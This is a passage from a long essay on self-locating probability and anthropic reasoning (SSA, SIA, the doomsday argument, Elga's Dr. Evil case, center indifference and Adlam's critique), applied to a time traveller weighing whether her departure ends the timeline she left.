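which is proportional to the Welsh share of the two populations. If Alice began by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that Wales is the bigger country goes from 1/2 to 3/4. Widening the class to the United Kingdom and North America changes the bottom of the fraction. But the Welsh share of the larger total is the British share of the total times the Welsh share of Britain, and Alice can still learn about each of these.

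That works well if the two shares are independent, but for the traveller they are not. Suppose other universes, unaffected by her trip, contain 1,000 more units of observers. The totals become 1,011 for Ending and 1,020 for Continuing, and her probability for Ending drops from 0.65 to 1,020/2,031, or 0.502. Her share of the people in the two timelines still favours Ending by 20 to 11. But if Ending is true, those people are also a smaller part of the whole (11 in 1,011 rather than 20 in 1,020), which almost exactly cancels the effect. Brewer and colleagues expect unknown quantities to be dependent as a rule, so their mathematics can accommodate this. Still, SSA will barely shift the probability for a traveller who thinks reality is very big and counts all the observers in it.

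The odds also depend on her theory of time. The calculation counted the source timeline's people even if their timeline has ended. It used center indifference, which gives equal prior probability to every person and time within one world. According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), people who accept *presentism*, the view that only the present exists, cannot apply center indifference across different times. A presentist traveller might therefore count only the people who exist now. If Ending is true, they are all in the new timeline. If Continuing is true and the two timelines share a present, she also counts the people now living in the source timeline. If each timeline has the same number of people, the odds of Ending are 2 to 1, and its probability is 2/3.

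### The doomsday argument

The figure of 10/11 comes from the same reasoning as the *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Bostrom's version uses your *birth rank*, your position in the sequence of all humans ever born. He puts it at roughly 60 billion. Suppose you are fairly optimistic and give a probability of 5 per cent to a total of 200 billion humans and 95 per cent to a total of 200 trillion. Under SSA, any particular birth rank up to 200 billion is a thousand times more probable if the smaller total is correct. The odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, so the probability that humanity ends fairly soon rises to 98 per cent.

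For people in the source timeline, Ending means early extinction and Continuing means a long future. Everyone in that timeline lives before the departure if Ending is true, but only a tenth do if Continuing is true, so finding themselves before the departure raises their probability for Ending. The traveller's probability rises less because the ten units in the new timeline exist either way.

Bostrom's *Incubator* case makes the inference seem more reasonable. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a dungeon, then tosses a fair coin and creates one person in each of cells 2 to 100 only if the coin lands heads. You wake in a cell and don't know its number. It seems natural to give heads a probability of 1/2 and to think that, if the coin landed heads, you have a 1/100 chance of being in cell 1. Then you step outside and see that your cell is cell 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads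 falls to 1/101. Anyone who rejects this result has to say which of the two natural assumptions was wrong.

Defenders of SIA reject the first. They think you should already give heads a probability of 100/101 when you wake, because there are a hundred people if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails. Seeing the number on the cell then lowers it to 1/2.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, explain why the cancellation is exact. Let N be the total number of people. Under SIA, the fact that you exist multiplies the probability of N = *n* by *n*:

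P(N = n | I exist) ∝ n × P(N = n)

Suppose that finding you exist multiplies the probability that there are *n* people by *n*. Learning your birth rank then multiplies it by 1/*n*, the chance of having that rank among *n* people. The two factors cancel, so you end up with the probability you started with. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first used this idea against the doomsday argument in 1992.

The traveller's case has the same two steps. Before she knows who she is, SIA changes the odds of Ending to Continuing from 1:1 to 11:20. Learning that she is the traveller then multiplies the odds by 20/11, which returns them to 1:1.

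Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, avoids the doomsday shift in another way. He holds that known physical chances should guide your beliefs once you know exactly who and when you are. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out after 100 billion people and a 50 per cent chance that it lasts for 100 quadrillion. If you know that you are the 70 billionth, you should give early extinction a probability of one half. It follows that if you did not know your birth rank at all, you should favour the long future by about a million to one. Thomas accepts this because knowing nothing about your own place is such a ridiculous position that we have no firm intuitions about it.

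Nobody knows the physical chance of Ending, so Thomas's principle doesn't apply to it directly. But Thomas also asks what people mean when they call two hypotheses equally likely, and the traveller's answer depends on what she means by her prior of one half. If that prior already takes her own place for granted, as everyday judgements do, then applying the SSA factor to it is a mistake. If it is the prior of someone who doesn't yet know who or when she is, SSA does take her to 20/31.

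Counting bits doesn't settle which it is, because the number of extra bits Continuing needs depends on how Hutter's method describes the traveller. If it describes her by her number on a list of everyone, Continuing needs log<sub>2</sub>(20/11) extra bits (about 0.86), which is exactly the SSA shift.

### What SSA costs

Bostrom tests SSA with three stories about Adam and Eve, who know that they are the first two people and that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. In one, a serpent assures Eve that she needn't worry about getting pregnant, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for her to be among the first two of billions of people. In another, Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and the couple then resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. Under SSA, they can then be almost sure that it is.

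In the third, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of this is one in ten thousand. Suppose that if no deer comes, there will eventually be ten billion people. The chance of being one of the first two is then 2 in 10 billion, whereas if a deer comes and they stay childless, it is 1. The odds of a deer become

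(1/10,000 × 1) : (9,999/10,000 × 2/10,000,000,000)

or about 500,000 to 1. Adam can put his feet up and wait for lunch.

Bostrom argues that if Adam had tried this, he would have been rational to expect a deer but almost certainly wrong. We can see this because we know that billions of people came later, which Adam can't know. His resolution would be a sign of a deer without causing one, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Bostrom also doesn't think that misleading two very unusual people counts against a rule. If ninety prisoners are in blue cells and ten are in red ones, and they all follow SSA and bet on blue, ten of them lose, but that is no reason to bet on red.

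This defence explains the story without magic, but Adam's advice to himself is still terrible. The case also doesn't require anyone to be the first human. Bostrom imagines a powerful world government in 2100 that faces a 90 per cent chance of a gamma-ray burst. It resolves to multiply the total number of humans ever to live by some large factor if the burst happens. With a factor of 1,000, the odds of a burst fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of less than one per cent.

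A traveller who has not yet left gets a similar result if she counts only the source timeline's people. If she decides to stay, that timeline has ten units of people whether or not departures end timelines, so she assigns a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that they do. If she decides to go, she assigns it 10/11. Yet her decision has no effect on whether departures end timelines, which is a matter of natural law.

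Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, argues more generally that penalising theories for the number of distinguishable observers they contain leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only observer. The penalty favours a world containing only you over a world of ten billion people by a factor of ten billion. Brewer and colleagues similarly find that, if you reason from your being a conscious human to the make-up of the conscious population, solipsism has the highest likelihood, though they regard the evidence as weak. A low enough prior on solipsism would offset the factor of ten billion, which is only about 33 bits, and a program that faked everyone else's behaviour might well need more than that. But a rule that has to be outweighed in this way is uncomfortable to rely on, and choosing SIA avoids the problem altogether.

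### What SIA costs

Under SIA, the traveller's probability stays at 1/2 only because exactly one person fits her evidence under each hypothesis. When the numbers differ, SIA can assign an extremely high probability to the hypothesis under which more people fit the evidence.

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher* thought experiment. In 2100, physicists have two theories left, and theoretical considerations favour neither. The first theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA implies that the second theory is a trillion times more likely.

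The physicist Ken Olum accepts this conclusion, but suggests that theories with very large universes may deserve a lower prior. He compares them to an offer from a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised ten million, so your probability that he will pay must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises.

Bostrom and Ćirković object that Occam's razor favors simpler theories, not theories with less matter, as Yudkowsky's example of the stars also suggests. They then change the story so that both theories imply universes of the same vast size, but one has a trillion times more observers in each region. A penalty for size therefore no longer favors either theory. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that an experiment will support the theory with more observers, and he loses. The experiment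 has a one in a million chance of being misleading, so the result reduces his odds from a trillion to one to about a million to one, and he willingly accepts the same bet again.

SIA's defenders answer that SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose two theories both place the Earth at the exact centre of a finite universe, but one adds a trillion times as many observers elsewhere. Only the people at the centre fit our evidence, and both theories have the same number of them, so SIA favours neither theory. SSA favours the emptier universe by a trillion to one. This is a fair reply when choosing between the two rules, but it doesn't show that the philosopher's bets are wise.

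The shepherd's case shows how the problem could arise in time travel. Suppose he believes that a thousand travellers have left before 2045, one after another, each from the history that the last one created. If Ending is true, only the final history reaches 2045, and it contains one shepherd like him. If Continuing is true, all 1,001 histories reach 2045, and suppose each contains a shepherd who can't tell himself from the others. If he starts with a probability of one half for Ending, SIA lowers it to 1/1,002. He becomes almost certain that departures are harmless without having investigated any of them.

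Thomas's approach has a similar consequence when a world contains many exact duplicates of a person and her surroundings. He thinks one has to accept it.

### Do time loops make it likely that we are in one?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, uses the number of observers to argue that time travel is more likely than it seems. Suppose people receive a message from the future and later send back nearly the same message. In a branching universe, sending it creates a new branch, where people receive it and send it again. This can repeat an enormous number of times before some small variation ends it. Turchin concludes that most observers like us are in such loops, so we probably live in a world where loops are possible, and are probably in one ourselves.

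He appeals to self-sampling, but which rule he needs depends on what we can assume exists. If there is a multiverse that contains both universes with loops and universes without them, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) is enough, because a random observer in it would probably be in a loop. But we would need independent reason to believe that the universes with loops exist. If we don't know whether any loops exist, the argument needs the self-indication assumption (SIA).

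Suppose the prior probability of loops is one in a thousand, and that if they exist, there are a million times as many people of every kind. Under SIA, the odds of loops go from 1:999 to 1,000,000:999, which makes loops 99.9 per cent likely. Under SSA, the probability stays at one in a thousand, because people like you are the same share of the population with or without loops.

Anyone who thinks the presumptuous philosopher is wrong can therefore reject the argument for the same reason. Someone who accepts SIA can instead question the number of observers. On Lewis's view, a time loop happens once and adds no observers. In exterminous hypertime, all of history repeats at later hypertimes with or without a loop, so the loop doesn't obviously add any repeats. Turchin's branching version does add branches. But in many-worlds quantum mechanics, the weights of all the branches add up to one however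 many there are. If we should expect to be in a branch in proportion to its weight, more branches don't mean more of us.

A loop that never ended would cause a further difficulty, because Isaacs and colleagues state their recipes for worlds with finitely many observers. If we multiplied its prior by infinity, an endless loop with any prior above zero would come out more probable than every finite rival, no matter how absurd the loop or how good the evidence for the rival.

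Even if Turchin is right about loops, his argument doesn't favour Ending over Continuing. Each history in the series runs at least until its message goes back. The same number of people live before that moment, and wonder what will happen to them after it, whether their history then stops or carries on.

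## Is any rule about one's own place rationally required?

SSA raised the traveller's probability for Ending to 0.65 when she counted everyone, while SIA left it at 0.5. But as she applied them, both rules gave everyone in a possible world the same chance of being her. If rationality requires this equal treatment, she has to decide what follows from it; otherwise, she may be free to ignore both rules.

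### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has built a replica of the base and put an exact duplicate of him inside. The duplicate, Dup, has all the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The Force will torture Dup if he doesn't surrender within ten minutes.

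Dr. Evil can't settle the matter by saying he knows who he is, because Dup would say the same and be wrong. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give a probability of one half to being Dup, and that he should surrender.

Elga's general principle is that *similar* centred worlds deserve equal probability. He calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres can't tell their situations apart.

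He argues for this with a coin. Researchers put a man named Al to sleep, toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and duplicate him however it lands. Both men wake in the morning, and neither can tell which one he is. Elga makes three claims about the probabilities each should have:

P(heads) = 0.1

P(heads | I am Al) = 0.1

P(heads | heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate) = 0.1

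If P(heads | I am Al) is 0.1, "tails and I am Al" must be nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". By the last claim, "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since they add up to 0.9, each has probability 0.45. "Heads and I am Al" has a ninth of that, 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate". The probability that I am Al is therefore 0.45 + 0.05, or one half.

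The last claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by changing the story so that only one man wakes: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would be sure the coin had landed heads, even if it had landed tails. Elga thinks that waking gives him no evidence about the coin, so he should stay 10 per cent confident that it landed heads.

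Elga admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with what this implies. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. The philosophers could respond by creating thousands of brains in vats themselves.

For the shepherd of 2030, whose life has so far been the same in both timelines, the principle assigns each timeline a probability of one half. It doesn't apply to the traveller's question of whether Ending or Continuing is true. She may feel exactly the same in either case, but the two cases belong to different possible worlds, so they are not similar in Elga's sense. Elga considers a stronger principle that would cover them and calls it absurd, because it would also require each of us to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. So the traveller can't argue that Ending and Continuing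 deserve equal probability just because they would feel the same to her.

### Does it matter what happens elsewhere?

Elga's argument assumes that a coin toss that doesn't affect the duplication shouldn't affect how confident Al is that he is Al. Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, turn this kind of assumption into a rule, the *Epistemic Separability Principle*. Suppose that everyone who has your current experiences is in one of a few places, such as the moon base and its replica. Given a full description of the universe, your probability of being in each place should depend only on what those places are like. Events elsewhere, such as in the Earth's core or on Neptune, make no difference unless they create another copy of you, because you might then be that copy.

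Sebens and Carroll need the separability principle for the many-worlds interpretation. In their example, Alice has measured a particle but hasn't yet looked at the result. There are two branches with a copy of her in each, so counting copies gives each result a probability of one half. Bob then measures another particle, but only in the "up" branch, and this splits that branch in two. If Alice still counts copies, her probability for "down" falls to one third, although nothing has happened to her or her detector. Under the separability principle, it stays at one half, as standard quantum mechanics requires.

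A stronger version adds that where the places are in space and time doesn't matter either. This restores Elga's verdict on Dr. Evil. If somebody swapped the moon base with a physically perfect replica, the universe would be exactly as before, so Dr. Evil must be equally likely to be in either.

We can apply Sebens and Carroll's principle to a source timeline that nobody can reach, though they don't discuss time travel. The shepherd of 2030 could be in either of two identical valleys, one in each timeline. Whether the source timeline stops ten years later makes no difference to either valley in 2030. The probability he assigns to being in the source timeline should therefore be the same under Ending as under Continuing. If someone tells him which timeline he is in, that news is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

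By 2045 the principle no longer settles the shepherd's case, because Continuing adds a second valley with a second shepherd. It never settles anything for the traveller. The principle is about where you are in a given universe, and she already knows that under each hypothesis because only one person has her evidence. She wants to know which universe is actual. The principle also gives her no reason to care less about the people in the source timeline. Even those who proposed it call the quantum version "well-motivated but not established beyond any doubt".

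### From duplicates to everyone

Elga's principle covers only people who can't tell themselves apart. The SSA calculation that gave the traveller 0.65 also assumed that she had an equal prior chance of being anyone in either timeline, however different their lives. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft paper by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, distinguishes two versions of center indifference. The weak version gives equal priors to any two person-times in one world that have the same evidence. The strong version, which the SSA calculation used, gives equal priors to all person-times in a world, whatever their evidence. The weak version doesn't take the traveller to 0.65, because nobody else in either timeline has her evidence.

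Center indifference has an awkward consequence in cosmology. Some theories predict enormous numbers of *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance, have a random experience and last only a moment. Suppose ordinary scientific methods supported a theory on which most observers with your exact evidence are such brains. If you accept center indifference, you must either doubt the theory or conclude that you are hallucinating. Even the weak version leads to this result if every ordinary person has many Boltzmann duplicates.

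Elga argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) that the reasoning only seems to undermine itself. The worry is that someone who is hallucinating has no real telescope data to support the theory. Elga compares this with a case of unreliable vision, which he analyses with a simple Bayesian model.

Dogramaci and colleagues also imagine that engineers are close to being able to keep people's brains in vats and feed them false experiences. Someone who accepts center indifference but insists that her own experiences are genuine must believe that most people's are genuine too. So the more promising the technology looks, the more she must expect that it will run into a problem or that humanity will end first.

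The draft explores an alternative called *center bias*, which gives a lower prior to being someone who is massively deceived. With a discount factor of 0.1, for instance, being a particular deceived person is a tenth as probable as being a particular undeceived person in the same world. One reason for it is that many defences of trusting your own senses do not extend to other people's. Some philosophers argue that you are entitled to trust yourself because otherwise you could not inquire into anything, but your inquiries don't depend in the same way on whether strangers in distant galaxies are deceived.

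### Trouble with the bias

The bias conflicts with ordinary beliefs about coins. In the draft's main example, one person lives in a green room on Monday and dies at the end of the day. A fair coin toss determines who lives on Tuesday. If it lands tails, someone is born in another green room. If it lands heads, someone is born in a white room under green light and wrongly believes the walls are green.

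Let *m* be the prior for "heads and Monday". On Monday the coin has not been tossed, so "tails and Monday" should also get *m*. "Tails and Tuesday" gets *m* as well, because nobody in the tails world is deceived. With a discount of 0.1, "heads and Tuesday" gets 0.1*m*. If these are the only possibilities, their priors sum to 1, so 3.1*m* = 1 and the prior for heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35. The discount therefore lowers the prior for heads below 1/2, even though the coin is fair, because heads would lead to somebody being wrong about a wall.

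The bias can also make you more confident for no good reason. Suppose your eyes are closed, you know that the wall in front of you will look red when you open them, and you think there is a tiny chance that trick lighting will cause the colour. Although you already knew that you would see red, the bias would lead you to lower the probability of a trick once you do, because a trick would now mean that you are deceived, which it did not while your eyes were closed.

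One way to avoid this is to discount a person's whole life if any part of it involves deception. Dogramaci and colleagues show that this brings back the trouble with coins. They also haven't found a satisfactory definition of "deceived". Defining it as having experiences that don't match reality fails, because someone who deliberately shines a red light on a white wall still knows the wall is white. Defining it as having rational beliefs that are false is circular, because the theory is supposed to explain which beliefs are rational.

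Another of their examples is closer to the traveller's problem. Eve knows she has a one in a hundred million chance of suddenly vaporizing. In the world where she vaporizes, she expects a future she won't have. If that counts as being deceived, the bias lowers her probability of vaporizing below the known chance. The same could happen to one of the traveller's friends in 2040. Suppose his odds of Ending to Continuing are 2 to 5, and he expects to see 2041. Under the SIA form of the bias, a discount of 0.1 would reduce the odds to 1 to 25. He would be much less worried about his world ending merely because he would be mistaken if it did.

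### A coin that can end the world

The conflict with coins doesn't depend on deception. Dogramaci and colleagues also describe a variant without it, which resembles the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. The following version is adapted from theirs, with the end of the world added. One person lives on Monday. That night, somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the world ends. If it lands tails, another person lives on Tuesday.

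By center indifference, the two people in the tails world get equal priors:

P(tails and Monday) = P(tails and Tuesday)

Given that it is Monday, a future toss of a fair coin has even odds:

P(heads and Monday) = P(tails and Monday)

If you are certain to be one of these people, the three possibilities add up to one:

P(heads and Monday) + P(tails and Monday) + P(tails and Tuesday) = 1

Each possibility therefore gets 1/3. The prior for heads is 1/3 and the prior for tails is 2/3, even though the coin is fair.

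Those who accept SIA keep the prior for heads at 1/2 by denying that you were certain to exist. They add the possibility that a world is actual but you never exist in it. This possibility takes up half of the heads world's probability, so heads with you, heads without you and the two people in the tails world get 1/4 each. Those who accept SSA keep both the 1/2 and the certainty that you exist, so they have to give "heads and Monday" the full 1/2 and the two people in the tails world 1/4 each. The odds given Monday are then 2 to 1 for heads. An appendix to the draft describes a third option, which is to accept the priors of 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails and stop expecting such priors to match the chances.

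| Approach | Prior for heads | Given that you exist | Given that it is Monday | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Certainty that you exist in either world |
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Even odds for a future toss |
| Prior weighted by population | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | A prior that matches the coin's chance |

Giving up center indifference doesn't remove the conflict. Builes, for instance, seems to prefer a version that covers only people who live at the same time, which would not require Monday and Tuesday to have equal priors. But if "tails and Tuesday" has any prior *t*, the remaining probability is split evenly between heads and tails on Monday, so the prior for heads is (1 − *t*)/2. This is 0.495 if *t* is 0.01. It is one half only if *t* is zero, which would mean being certain in advance that you are not the person who lives on Tuesday.

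The SSA result is a small version of the doomsday argument. Someone who knows that it is Monday assigns a probability of two thirds to a fair coin ending the world, even though nobody has tossed it yet. According to Dogramaci and colleagues, supporters of SSA sometimes answer that the error becomes negligible once there are enough observers. The draft doesn't choose between the approaches. In any case, the traveller's situation is different, because nobody has told her friends the chance that Ending is true. If physicists told them that departures end the source timeline half the time, they could reason as in the Monday case.

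### Could any split be reasonable?

Adlam doubts that there is a correct rule. She calls self-locating uncertainty *pure* if all the remaining possibilities belong to one possible world, and *superficial* if they belong to different ones. The person who wakes without an alarm has superficial uncertainty, because a biological process determined when she woke. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is pure, because no process determined which of the two men he is. Once he knows all about both of them, nothing further could guide him.

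Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, illustrates the point with seven duplicates, each with her hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. Each has to bet on her own colour before looking in a mirror. If she wants the seven to win as much as possible in total, she should treat the colours as equally probable. But if she knows that the duplicate with red hair will die too soon to enjoy any winnings, she could sensibly bet as if red had a probability of zero.

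In general, suppose that she gives the winnings of duplicate *i* a weight *c<sub>i</sub>*. The probabilities that serve her best are

p<sub>i</sub> = c<sub>i</sub> / Σc<sub>j</sub>

so they follow from her goals alone, and no experiment could correct them. An ordinary gambler, by contrast, can decide to win as much as possible and still have to find out how often a coin lands heads. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, pure self-locating probabilities only record how much someone cares about each duplicate.

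Someone who wants only to believe the truth may still have to divide her probability equally, but she also needs to know what to divide it among. A die has six faces, which suggests 1/6 for a one, but it also lands either on one or not on one, which suggests 1/2. We can settle this by studying how people throw dice, but with duplicates there is no throw to study. In one of Adlam's examples, five copies spend a year in comas and get food in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Dividing equally among people gives each copy 1/5. If their masses end up in the same proportions as their food, dividing equally among kilograms gives the heaviest copy 10/18.

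This also affects Elga's argument about Al. When only one man wakes, whether he is Al depends on the coin, so his uncertainty is superficial and the coin's chance is a good guide. Adlam denies that we can infer anything from this about the case in which both wake.

Builes defends indifference in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. According to Adlam, one of his arguments is that the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another are missing, because the hypothesis that you are one duplicate can't be simpler or explain more than the hypothesis that you are the other. Adlam replies that if no reason could ever favour either hypothesis, then no reason requires giving them equal probability. She has no objection to people who choose equal shares, which remain a natural choice, but she claims that people who divide their probability differently are not being irrational.

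For cases in which the number of people varies, she recommends first assigning probabilities to whole worlds, then dividing each world's probability among the people in it. In the coin example, heads gets 1/2 and stays at 1/2 after you learn that it is Monday. This preserves both the fairness of the coin and your certainty that you exist. The drawback is that when you learn something, your new probabilities don't always match the ones you had previously assigned conditional on it.

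### Which kind of uncertainty does the traveller have?

The traveller is uncertain about which possible world is actual, so her uncertainty isn't purely self-locating. Adlam accepts that there may be a rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to whole possible worlds, so her argument doesn't imply that all priors for Ending are equally good.

It does rule out some adjustments that the number of observers seemed to require. The shepherd in 2045 would no longer have to lower his probability of Ending from 1/2 to 1/3 because Continuing contains two of him. After a thousand departures, he also would not become almost certain that departures are harmless.

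Still, the traveller's position resembles Dr. Evil's. Adlam thinks that ordinary probabilities have correct values partly because we can test them or study the process behind the outcome. The traveller can't test hers, and she knows of no process that selected the laws of nature. If Dr. Evil's probabilities are a matter of choice for these reasons, hers may seem to be too.

Unlike Dr. Evil, she has a fact to be right about. Her friends either reach 2041 or they don't, and a description of reality that never mentions her would include the answer. Well-tested physics could also make one answer more likely, as it does for the photon that flies out of reach. Dr. Evil could have a complete description of the moon base and its replica and still not know which man he is.

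### Why one's own place may have to count

Keeping self-location out of the choice between theories faces a serious objection. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) imagine two theories on which the universe is finite but has a vast population. A physical constant is 34.31 on the first theory and 34.59 on the second. About one in 20 of the people who measure the constant get a reading of 34.31 if the first theory is true, compared with one in 1,000 if the second is.

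You do the experiment and get 34.31. "Someone like me got 34.31" is useless as evidence, for the reason Bostrom gave about the background radiation, but "I got 34.31" favours the first theory by a factor of 50. (The paper gives 20, which doesn't fit its own figures.) If facts about your own place could never change the odds between theories, you could learn almost nothing from experiments in a very large universe. Adlam suggests that much scientific reasoning of this kind may involve only superficial uncertainty, but she hasn't shown that it does.

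Dorr and Arntzenius propose a rule based on *observer-time*, the total length of all observers' lives. Given a theory, your prior probability of having some property should equal the share of observer-time you expect people with that property to have. If everyone lives equally long and the traveller starts with a prior of one half for Ending, the rule gives Ending the SSA probability of 20/31. If Ending also cuts short the lives of the people in 2040, there is slightly less observer-time in total, so the traveller's share is slightly larger and Ending is slightly more probable.

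They reject SIA's preference for theories with more observers for much the same reason as Bostrom does. If the universe is finite, that preference would make us confident, without any further research, that intelligent life evolves very easily.

Their rule depends on what counts as an observer. If rocks counted, we would have strong evidence against theories with a high ratio of rocks to living things. If only bipeds with five toes counted, no evidence could reduce your confidence that you are one. Dorr and Arntzenius don't believe there is a single sharp boundary, and they allow reasonable people to blur it in different ways. They also prove that the boundary doesn't affect how new evidence should change probabilities you already have, as long as everyone you might be counts as an observer. This result helps physicists but not the traveller, because no new observation will ever distinguish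 Ending from Continuing. Whatever she decides about observers will therefore keep affecting her odds.

Infinite populations make the starting point even less certain. In exterminous hypertime, for example, history may repeat endlessly, and a share of an infinite total is undefined. Dorr and Arntzenius discuss an endless road with a wall across it. Houses are 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east, and you live in one of them. If you consider longer and longer stretches of road around the wall, the share of houses to the west approaches 100/101. If you instead add one house on each side at a time, the share stays at 1/2.

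They suggest averaging the simple methods, with more weight on the simpler ones. With equal weights, your probability of living in the west would be about 0.75. The example doesn't determine the weights, and someone who believed in endless hypertime would have to choose them too.

### What "the source timeline" means

Dorr and Arntzenius report an objection to rules like this one from the physicist Sean Carroll. He compares two theories that differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. If the lizards existed and we were typical observers, we would probably be lizards, so our being human seems to rule them out before anyone has looked. Dorr and Arntzenius accept that conclusion if there are no other observers beyond the Earth, but point out that if there were quadrillions of observers elsewhere, our being human would be little evidence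 against the lizards.

*Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, a blog post, offers a different answer. We understand the name "Tau Ceti" as referring to a star some way from our own. So a theory that puts ten trillion lizards there is partly about us, because it implies that they live somewhere other than where we do. Even if most observers are lizards on that theory, it doesn't predict that we would be lizards, so our being human is no evidence against it.

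The traveller's term "source timeline" works the same way, because it refers to the history she left. If Continuing is the claim that nine more units of people are born in that history after she leaves, it already implies that she isn't one of them. Her being somewhere else is then no evidence against Continuing, and her probability for Ending stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 0.65.

She could also state Continuing as a general law, "whenever someone travels to the past, the history they leave continues", which doesn't mention her. The blog post's argument then doesn't apply, and anyone who accepts the observer-time rule gets 0.65 again. But that prior of one half has to belong to someone who doesn't yet know who she is, so she can't also use it for the version about the history she left.

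## What constraints should the prior satisfy?

The rules about one's own place only adjust a prior, so somebody has to choose one first. The traveller began with invented figures of 0.2 for Ending, 0.5 for Continuing and 0.3 for Single History. Her observations will never correct the relative probabilities of Ending and Continuing, but she can still choose them badly, for instance by contradicting herself or by calling a hypothesis unlikely because it would be terrible if true.

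Philosophers disagree about how many constraints a rational prior must satisfy. A post on the M-Phi blog, *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), describes a range of views. Radical subjective Bayesians require only precise probabilities that obey the laws of probability. Moderate subjective Bayesians also want probabilities to match known physical chances, and often to agree with the opinions one expects to hold later. Objective Bayesians add a principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Nobody seems to have tested priors for Ending against constraints like these, but doing so takes only a little arithmetic.

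### One unit of probability to share

If exactly one of several rival hypotheses is true, coherence requires their probabilities to add up to one. The usual argument for this uses bets. Suppose the traveller has ruled out Single History and gives both Ending and Continuing a probability of 0.6. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Ending is true, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Continuing is true. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and are worth exactly a dollar, so she loses 20 cents whichever hypothesis is true, even though nobody in her timeline could ever find out which ticket won.

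Coherence limits how far caution can raise a probability. In the 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who offers to save an astronomical number of people for five dollars. The stranger asks whether anybody can be so sure he is lying that they could make that many statements with equal confidence and be wrong only once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't. But if this were a reason to raise the probability of every far-fetched claim, the probabilities would sum to more than one.

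For example, "doorbells are the only household objects that end worlds" and "light switches are the only household objects that end worlds" can't both be true. Someone who gives each claim of this kind a probability of one in a thousand, just to be safe, has none left after a thousand objects. Likewise, the traveller can't raise the probability of Ending as a precaution without lowering that of Continuing or Single History.

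Coherence is difficult because nobody can work out everything their beliefs imply. Yudkowsky describes someone who gives a mathematical theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then hears of a plausible lemma that implies the theorem, and gives the two together 90 per cent. The theorem alone must be at least as probable as the two together, so the original 50 per cent was an understandable mistake.

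The traveller is bound to make mistakes of this kind, since philosophers keep inventing models of time travel. She can prepare by reserving some probability for models she hasn't heard of. If she reserves 0.1, her other probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27, and the odds of Ending to Continuing stay at 2 to 5.

### Leaving room to be wrong

No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. In *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky suspects that only universes with an orderly sequence of causes and effects can be real, but he warns against giving other universes a probability of zero. If you did, you couldn't change your mind even if Professor McGonagall turned up tomorrow with a time-travel necklace from Harry Potter.

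The prior should give Ending a probability above zero. Nobody could ever prove the traveller wrong, but indirect evidence can still change how likely Ending is. In the earlier example, an experiment that ruled out parallel universes raised the probability of Ending from 2/7 to 1/2. If it had started at zero, it would have stayed there, even if physicists had later refuted every model on which the source timeline continues.

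Contradictions are an exception, since the prior can give them zero probability. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) write a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a stranger who claims to have magical powers. Pascal won't give a positive probability to every promise the stranger might make, because the stranger might promise him a round square chocolate cake. A world ending isn't a contradiction, since a computer program can overwrite an old state.

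A positive probability can be so small that it is no better than zero in practice. Yudkowsky considers a prior of one in a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. On a very generous estimate, the evidence a person could take in over a century would favour one hypothesis over another by at most a factor of 1 followed by 10<sup>26</sup> zeros, so someone with that prior would go on disbelieving whatever happened. The traveller therefore needs a prior for Ending that is large enough for some possible discovery in physics to make Ending credible, and 0.2 easily meets that requirement.

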